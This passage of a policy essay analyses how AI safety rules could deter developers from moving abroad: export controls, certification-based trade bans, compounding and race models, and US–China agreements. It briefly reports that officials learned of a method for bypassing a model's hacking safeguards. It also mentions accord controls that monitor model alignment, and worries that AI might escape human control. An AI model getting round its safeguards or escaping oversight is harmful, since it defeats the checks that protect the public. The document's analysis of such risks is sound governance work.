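The rules have loosened and tightened over the past year. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said in November that it had halted H200 shipments to China.

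On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. The rule could matter a lot because Chinese companies may get about a quarter of their computing power from such centres. A week later, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. One was Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer in Singapore that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of Congress from both parties want to add stricter chip rules to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them.

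### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably, supplying perhaps a third of China's AI compute. One likely route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

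China's own chips have weakened the controls much less so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei lags partly because export controls also limit how quickly it can improve and expand its production.

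These limits matter less for a developer thinking of moving to escape an American safety rule than for China as a whole. Smugglers can supply some chips, but at higher prices and with a risk of losing them. If chips made up half of a project's costs, a chip price rise of about 24% would offset a 10% efficiency gap with 2% friction.

### Cutting off foreign users of a model

In June 2026, a US order extended export controls from chips to particular AI models and led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

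The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic wrote that officials seemed to have learned of a way to bypass safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but objected to the lack of a clear legal process.

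Blocking only foreign users is difficult because many companies build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to Anthropic's service. The US government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the export control order, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

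A foreign company that builds its products on an American model, as Manus did with Claude, could therefore lose its most important input within hours. The same order would have little effect on a developer that trains its own models or has already downloaded open weights. Repeated orders would encourage foreign customers to switch to open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to advanced AI more than regulation does.

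### Refusing to trade with places that allow unsafe AI

American export controls depend largely on who the buyer is. A Chinese developer that adopted every safety measure in the EU's rules would get no more American chips for doing so. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making trade depend on how well each country regulates AI.

Under one proposal, governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify countries that have adopted them and can enforce them. National regulators would continue to supervise companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips, models and other inputs.

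One possible standard would require developers to get a licence before training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. The developers themselves would also need to be licensed, as would operators of large data centres. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, so it wouldn't need its own team of experts.

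Trager and colleagues base the plan partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country fails to meet them. The organization doesn't need to punish anyone, because countries with valuable markets do so under their own laws.

### How certification would deter a haven

Under ordinary market-access rules, a developer can sell a safe version of its AI in Europe and an unsafe version elsewhere. Under certification, Europe would refuse both versions if the developer's country were uncertified. The developer would also lose business customers around the world who use AI to make goods for certified markets.

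Suppose unsafe AI is 10% more efficient, friction is 2%, and a developer can move at no cost to an uncertified country that is otherwise just as good. Moving is not worthwhile if the developer would lose more than about 11% of its sales. With a tenfold efficiency gap, it would have to lose more than 90%. A group of countries with a moderate share of the world market could therefore deter developers from moving when the gap is 10%, but almost every valuable market would have to join if the gap were tenfold.

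The government of the uncertified country would also face pressure. Its careful developers would lose foreign customers just as its reckless developers would, which gives the careful ones a reason to lobby for better rules. In the earlier example, places A and B each gained $1 billion by loosening their rules. If loosening them also cost each place more than $1 billion in trade, both would stay strict.

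Governments often leave others to bear the cost of imposing sanctions. To avoid this, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government would have to change its law to stop it.

They don't think national regulation is enough without international governance, so they disagree with Christiano about cases where the efficiency gap is small. But their plan could start with a few countries, which could use access to their markets to persuade others to join.

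### Objections to certification

The most practical difficulty is detecting uncertified AI. A customs officer inspecting a car can't see which AI model its engineers used, and a company can send software abroad without going through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. If inspectors detected only half of the banned sales, certified countries would need to account for about 22% of a developer's sales, rather than 11%, to deter the move in the example.

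Members would also find it much easier to exclude a small haven than a leading AI power. If the United States stayed out, the EU would have to give up American AI or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that if even one major market left, others could follow, particularly in the version that requires every member to enforce the restrictions.

Another problem is that a country might use inspections to learn its rivals' technical secrets, so the plan leaves inspections of the most advanced companies to their own governments. Those governments have the most to hide, and the organisation would depend heavily on their honesty.

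World trade law probably wouldn't prevent restrictions on AI built abroad. It allows measures to protect safety, health and essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for local companies. A ban based on an agreed international standard would be easier to defend than one that a single government designed, though countries could still dispute whether trade law covers AI models.

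The record of similar arrangements is encouraging but hard to interpret. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' rules against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure how much money laundering this prevented. A country might likewise pass the required AI laws without making its developers much safer.

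The plan also covers only civilian AI. A government could protect an unsafe project by placing it under military control, where it would need neither certification nor foreign customers.

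## Does a small efficiency gap stay small in its effects?

A small efficiency gap could have a large effect in two ways. Money invested in unsafe AI might earn slightly more each year until it made up most of the world's wealth. Or unsafe developers might be slightly earlier to reach a technology that gives most of the reward to whoever develops it first. With a 10% gap, compounding is usually slow, though it is faster if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In a race, a 10% handicap matters most when rivals are nearly level.

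### Compounding with a tenfold gap

In his Arbital essay, Christiano writes that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investment by 30 to 1,000 every decade. He doesn't show his working, but multiplying two ordinary growth rates by ten gives roughly the same figures. The world economy grows by roughly 4% a year. Ten times that is 40%, which compounds to a factor of about 29 over a decade (1.4^10). If other investments return 10% a year, ten times that is 100%, which compounds to a factor of about 1,000 (2^10).

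Both figures are too high because the rest of the economy also grows during the decade. Allowing for this reduces 29 to about 20, and 1,000 to about 400. The conclusion still holds. If unsafe AI started with 1% of the world's investment, it would have half within about 8 to 16 years.

### Compounding with a 10% gap

With a 10% efficiency gap, unsafe AI earns 5.5% a year when safe AI earns 5%. After a year, a dollar invested in unsafe AI has become $1.055 and a dollar invested in safe AI has become $1.05, a difference of less than half a percent. At these rates, unsafe investment takes 146 years to double relative to safe investment. If safe AI earned 100% a year and unsafe AI earned 110%, the same doubling would take 14 years.

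| Yearly return on safe AI | Unsafe doubles relative to safe, 10% gap | Unsafe grows from 1% to half of the total, 10% gap | Same growth, tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146 years | 967 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 77 years | 508 years | 8 years |
| 30% | 30 years | 201 years | 4 years |
| 100% | 14 years | 94 years | 3 years |

The danger of a given gap therefore depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow. Even if the economy grew 100% a year, a government would have more than a decade to respond to a 10% gap. With a tenfold gap, it might have less than one term of office.

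Nobody knows how high returns will go. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months if AI took over all AI research and nothing else slowed it down. Something else may well slow it down, such as a shortage of training data, and faster AI progress doesn't raise returns across the economy by the same factor. But the estimate is a reason to take the 100% row seriously.

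### What could make compounding faster

The table is based on the assumption that a system with 10% more output earns a 10% higher return, such as 5.5% instead of 5%. That is about right for an asset that lasts, such as land, where 10% more rent is 10% more income, but wrong for anything a project quickly uses up. Suppose $100 of computing produces $105 of work over a year and is then worthless. An unsafe system would produce $115.50 from the same $100, so its return would be 15.5% instead of 5%. Unsafe investment would then double relative to safe investment in about seven years, not 146. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so the doubling time for AI is probably between these two figures.

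Differences in saving also compound. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why these differences have mattered less in the past than one might expect. When the rich accumulate capital, each extra machine is worth less because there are only so many workers to use it, so returns fall and wages rise. Once AI and robots can do all the work, this correction disappears, and whoever persistently saves or earns more keeps pulling further ahead.

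Trammell writes about rich and poor families, but the point also applies to unsafe AI. If safe investors spend a fifth of their income, an unsafe system reinvests everything, and both earn a 5% return, the unsafe share doubles relative to the safe one in about 72 years, even without an efficiency gap. A 10% efficiency gap shortens this to 48 years. How much an unsafe system's owners consume could matter more than how efficient the system is.

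### Taxes, fines and seizure

A tax that applies equally to safe and unsafe AI only slows the divergence between them. At a 20% tax, returns of 5% and 5.5% become 4% and 4.4%, and the ratio of unsafe to safe AI's wealth takes 181 years to double. To stop the divergence, a government has to treat unsafe AI differently. A 9.1% levy on an unsafe system's output cancels a 10% advantage, whether the asset lasts or the project uses it up. If unsafe AI were ten times as efficient, the levy would have to be 90%.

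A single fine only delays an unsafe investor. Taking 10% of their assets sets them back 22 years when safe AI returns 5%, but only about two years when it returns 100%. Fines therefore have to recur more often as growth speeds up.

Christiano also mentions expropriation. With a 10% gap and a 5% safe return, the authorities could keep the unsafe share from growing by seizing one unsafe investment in 211 each year. With the same gap and a 100% safe return, they would have to seize about one in 21. With a tenfold gap and a 5% safe return, they would have to find and seize 30% of all unsafe investment every year.

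Trammell thinks that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality under full automation. Christiano's argument doesn't require a measure that strong. As long as the condition for staying holds, an unsafe project abroad earns less than a safe one at home, so its earnings compound more slowly and its share gradually shrinks.

### Why a small edge can decide a race

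Suppose a safe and an unsafe developer start together on a project that takes 30 months at full efficiency. If the unsafe developer works at full efficiency and the safe one at 90%, the safe one finishes more than three months later. If the first to finish takes the whole prize, the safe developer gets nothing because of a 10% gap. But with a six-month head start, the safe developer would still win.

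How often the faster developer wins also depends on luck. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe a contest between two states to build superintelligence, in which the front-runner's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

The front-runner's chance of winning depends on Δ, its lead in capability, and σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. With no lead, each state has a 50% chance. A lead of 0.1 raises the front-runner's chance to 73% if σ is 0.1, but only to 55% if σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the front-runner's chance approaches 100%, however small its lead.

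### Spending a lead on safety

In the best-known model of such a race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

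When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can work out how safe it can be and still win. If it is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake it, which gives the second team an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without provoking a challenge. When e is at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.1 allows only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. When e is 0.5, the same lead allows a 20% chance, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

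In this model, the race is much less dangerous when the efficiency gap is small. The table shows the chance of disaster at maximum enmity when complete safety sets a team back by the whole range of ability among the teams, and when it sets a team back by a tenth of that.

| Teams | Cost of complete safety | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Whole range | 50% | 67% |
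| Two | A tenth of the range | 0% | 10% |
| Five | Whole range | 80% | 83% |
| Five | A tenth of the range | 0% | 22% |

When safety reduces efficiency only slightly, skimping on it rarely changes who wins, so fewer teams do it. This supports Christiano's view that the size of the gap matters a great deal. The remaining danger is in close races, which are more common with more teams. The table also shows why Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can be harmful, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. But each team in their model chooses its safety level only once and can't respond if a rival slows down.

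### When shared danger restrains the follower

Rivals also have a reason to hold back when a disaster would ruin everyone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge covers. Once it goes further, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

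Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Compared with keeping pace with safety, racing adds 1 − g of extra capability per unit of time. What the firms do depends on how the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate, compares with the value of that extra capability:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.** The danger is too small to outweigh what both would gain by advancing together.
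- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back.** Each firm prefers restraint if its rival is restrained, but racing if its rival races.
- **Above (1 − g)α, constant racing can't last.** A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at 50% of full speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to restrain the firms. Faster safety research therefore helps directly and makes restraint more attractive.

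When the firms do hold back, the leader stops, or slows to the pace of safety research, until the follower catches up, and then both advance together. The leader does this only if safety research isn't too far behind. Slowing down for a rival that never reciprocates is a mistake in the middle range, but the loss can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, it reduces the leader's expected payoff by about 1.5%.

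Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for six months and safety advances at half speed, it can secretly gain three months' worth of full-speed development before its rival reacts. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and slow detection or deep distrust can lead both firms to race until disaster is certain. Seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too, whereas in the 2013 model, seeing a rival's strength can encourage risk-taking.

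Both models assume that firms know how dangerous their technology is, but real developers disagree about this by a wide margin.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower's choice depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none but lowers capability by 0.15. In one case, the front-runner leads by 0.2, σ is 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the front-runner pauses and the follower races, and the front-runner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. If a catastrophe is four times as bad, the follower pauses too. So a leader will sometimes accept a handicap even when its rival refuses one, and a rival that fears catastrophe enough won't take advantage of the leader's pause.

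### How much a delay changes the odds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of a race among three labs, from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to devote to making AI more capable. A disaster at any lab would destroy the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch later. A 12-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

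On these assumptions, a small handicap hardly matters. If one lab lost a tenth of its research computing, roughly the equivalent of 90% efficiency, it would finish an 18-month project about 18 days late, and its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 32.4%.

A rule in a leading jurisdiction would slow all the labs there equally, so only labs elsewhere would gain. The next table applies Gan's formula to a contest between three labs that follow such a rule and arrive 18 days late and one foreign lab that ignores it. It also shows the results if the contest is ten times as sensitive to arrival dates, which makes it close to winner-takes-all.

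| Foreign lab's position | Sensitivity to arrival dates | Its chance of winning without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Gan's estimate | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| Three months behind | Gan's estimate | 21.0% | 21.8% |
| Level | Ten times higher | 25.0% | 34.2% |
| Three months behind | Ten times higher | 3.4% | 5.2% |

The rule makes a large difference only when the contest is close to winner-takes-all and the foreign lab is level with the regulated one. A three-month lead, about what the best American models have over Chinese open-weight ones, would offset most of the effect. If the safety rule also delayed research by months, the foreign lab would gain far more.

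Small incentives can still drive a dangerous race. In Gan's main scenario, the three labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they set a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Each lab bears only a third of the harm its speed causes but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier. A racing lab would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the danger by 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together.

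If one lab almost stops its research on its own, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, which supports Christiano's preference for rules over individual good intentions.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and chooses the sensitivity to arrival dates so that racing labs spend half their computing on research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%. The model leaves out the income labs earn along the way and their ability to react to a rival's progress.

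### Do people race when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how 338 people behaved in such a contest, a race played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

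Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that it would. They looked for the effects of rivalry only afterwards, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses.

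The result fits the idea that being ahead makes it easier to accept the slower pace of safe development. It is weak evidence about a 10% gap, because unsafe players moved 50% faster, and even weaker evidence about governments or companies with thousands of staff.

### Technologies without a finish line

All these models assume that arriving early is valuable. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that it usually isn't, at least for the balance of power between countries. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander expected AI to be more like stealth aircraft, where being two years behind means having somewhat worse technology instead of none.

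Followers can even have an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a late entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. They also suggest that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize. A developer with a 10% handicap in such a race loses some sales each year but can recover them later. A country's companies may also gain more from using AI well than from having developed it first.

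Alexander makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, where a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. Writing before GPT-5, he was sceptical of this scenario because computing power seemed to be the limit. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the exception deserves more weight than he gave it. He also points out that AI improving this quickly would be very hard to control, which makes winning with unsafe AI least worthwhile in the very scenario where a lead matters most.

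### Will the gap grow or shrink?

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed gap of 10%, but the gap could grow or shrink. Research can shrink it, especially when developers share the results. If a safety method costs $100 million to develop, it adds 10% to the cost of a single $1 billion project, but only 1% to each of ten such projects that share the expense. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies collaborate on shared research problems, partly because doing so builds trust. Anthropic's classifiers show how quickly the overhead of one kind of safeguard can fall.

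*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would take time and resources away from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Labs may also respond to better safety research by speeding up, which would cancel some of its benefit. In one of Gan's examples, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. The chance falls only to 66% because they devote more computing to capability research.

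If every lab immediately published its capabilities research, however, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs would withhold some discoveries, and publishing would also help foreign rivals and anyone else who wanted to build unsafe AI.

More capable systems could widen the gap because they are harder to supervise. An evaluator can check a short program in minutes, but might need weeks to check a scientific argument that no human could have produced. And if AI progress became ten times faster, a five-week safety review would put a developer about as far behind as a one-year delay does now.

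Whether the efficiency gap grows or shrinks can matter more than its initial size. Suppose safe AI returns 100% a year and the gap starts at 10%. If the gap halves every two years, unsafe investment never gains more than about 18% relative to safe investment. If the gap doubles every two years, unsafe investment doubles relative to safe investment in about six years, compared with 14 if the gap stays constant.

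A widening gap would also undermine rules that work at first. With a 20% location advantage and 2% friction, a leading jurisdiction can withstand a gap of up to 17.6%. A 10% gap that doubles every two years would pass that limit in about 20 months.

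## Would the leading jurisdictions act, and would their rules work?

Christiano's claim depends on two uncertain assumptions, that governments in the leading jurisdictions will regulate AI and that their rules will burden unsafe projects more than safe ones. In early December 2026, the US federal government relied mainly on voluntary commitments, and China's binding rules mostly covered AI services offered to the public. A government willing to regulate could still design its rules badly, since some weak rules lower safety and unsafe systems may pass the tests meant to catch them.

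### The fear of handing over the lead

Politicians and companies often argue that a country that restrains its AI developers will hand the lead to a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. In China, Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies.

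President Trump puts the argument more bluntly. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

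The fear that foreign companies will overtake its own can stop a government from regulating, even if none of its companies would leave. The condition for staying doesn't include this fear because it covers only what one company would earn in each place.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers considerably, and leading without safeguards makes the country more secure. Abiri disputes all three claims.

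### How long would a lead last?

On a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri points out that this happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Knowledge spread through published models, researchers who changed jobs and cheaper training methods.

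Later estimates still put Chinese models several months behind, so the lead has lasted longer than these figures suggest. Rivals soon match each new American model, but by then American companies have usually built a better one.

A modest rule would shrink such a lead slowly. Suppose the United States is 6.5 months ahead and a rule slows its developers by 10%, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China would need 65 months to catch up. If the rule halved American speed, China would need only 13. Abiri's figures come from a period of ordinary competition, so they provide little evidence about AI that rapidly improves itself.

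### How much do rules slow developers?

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up an industry. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and this has cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

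The finance and drug examples compare a fast approval process with a slow one, not with no approval process. They are good evidence that governments can reduce regulatory friction, but not that they can eliminate it.

In one of Abiri's Chinese examples, Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot, while regulators completed a security assessment. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a developer six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much for the same result. Baidu's disadvantage was probably smaller, because it could keep improving the model while it waited. Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks.

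Abiri accepts that bad rules can do damage, and concludes that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do. That seems right for testing and disclosure, which add perhaps 1% to 2% to training costs. It is less convincing for long pauses, which delay development however well officials run them.

### Would leading without safeguards make a country safer?

By contrast, Abiri expects that AI without safeguards would first make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then help more people develop biological weapons, and might eventually escape human control. Abiri also expects that a country that races to develop AI will end up equipping its rivals, because capabilities spread within months.

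US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Some rules would satisfy both of them. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, preserves a country's lead and keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. The conflict is over rules that would delay, by months, the models that defenders need.

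### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far chosen to cooperate with companies rather than impose legal duties on them. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review their most advanced models, but the White House kept the text private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

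On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
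- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
- An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

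| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

There is no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

Gan applied his model of three competing labs to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the labs down, because each would still gain as much by speeding up. Audits could reduce the danger somewhat by making labs do more safety work. In the model, requiring all three labs to raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes the 75%, assumes that the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's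 risk and the government capped that risk. The accord provides for assessors but not a cap.

Trump has left some room for stronger measures. In Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that AI had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Frudd reports that he then told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules that wouldn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Until Congress acts, the binding American rules for advanced models are mainly those of a few states.

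### China's rules for AI models

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must carry out security assessments, register their algorithms and uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Abiri notes that the government dropped a stricter plan to license every service in advance, and that scholars attribute such leniency partly to competition with the United States.

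Baidu's six-month wait shows that a leading country will sometimes slow its own companies during a race. But the Chinese government was mostly protecting its control over information, a benefit it keeps for itself. It has less reason to accept a delay that mainly protects people in other countries.

The 2023 rules also apply only to products offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them.

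### Talks between the two governments

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year.

Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

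Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

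None of these agreements limits what either country's companies may build. The incident channel could still make such limits easier to agree later, because governments are more likely to accept limits on their own developers if they hear about accidents in the other country. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though neither government has published any.

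### Why two leaders would need an agreement

Christiano distinguished action by the most efficient jurisdictions from international coordination. Much of that distinction disappears when the leading jurisdictions are two rival powers, the United States and China. A strict American law would not restrain companies whose staff, customers and data centres are already in China, and a strict Chinese law would not restrain OpenAI. Both governments would have to act to cover most of the leading developers, and each would have to believe that the other would keep its law in place. This would amount to an agreement between rivals, even if each passed its own law and they signed no treaty.

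An agreement between the leading jurisdictions would be much easier to reach than a worldwide treaty. Each government would have to monitor one main rival instead of nearly 200 countries. Developers could try to move to a third country, such as the UAE, but the United States could refuse to supply them with chips.

If one country is clearly ahead, it could also act first. With a 6.5-month lead and a rule that slows development by 10%, the United States would have several years to persuade China to follow. If the two were level, whichever acted first would fall behind immediately.

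### When would a country slow down out of self-interest?

Roussel and colleagues challenge the common view that a country always does better by racing. In their two-state model, a state that pauses accepts a handicap of 0.15 in capability to avoid a 15% risk of catastrophe. The pausing state can still win, so "pausing" is closer to slow, safe development than to a ban.

The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states. A threshold of 2 means a state pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as winning would be good.

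| Case | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes everything, but pausing costs only 0.05 of capability | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first case, both states race if they estimate the figure to be below 1.6, and both pause if they estimate it to be above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause, and an agreement that both could verify would be most valuable in this range.

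The last row is the most favorable to Christiano's claim. The original model uses one number for both the handicap from pausing and the risk from racing. This row lowers the handicap but keeps the risk at 15%. If safe development is only slightly slower, a state may prefer it even when its rival races.

The model is very simple. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although real leaders also think about the next election. Both states know who is ahead and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Neither can react to the other's choice, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds.

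Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But a state's choice depends on what its leaders believe. Trump has called AI "almost completely good" and expects the winner to take everything. A leader who really believed both would race to develop AI, though Trump's public statements may partly be a bargaining position.

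### How a weak rule can lower safety

Governments also have to decide which companies to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company.

In their model, one company, the generalist, builds an AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a market such as medicine or law. Both can invest in safety and performance, and customers pay more for a safer or better-performing product. In the basic example, the two companies split the revenue equally. Each pays for its own work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

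1. Without regulation, the generalist raises safety from 0 to 0.25, and the specialist raises it further to 0.5.
2. The government requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeds.
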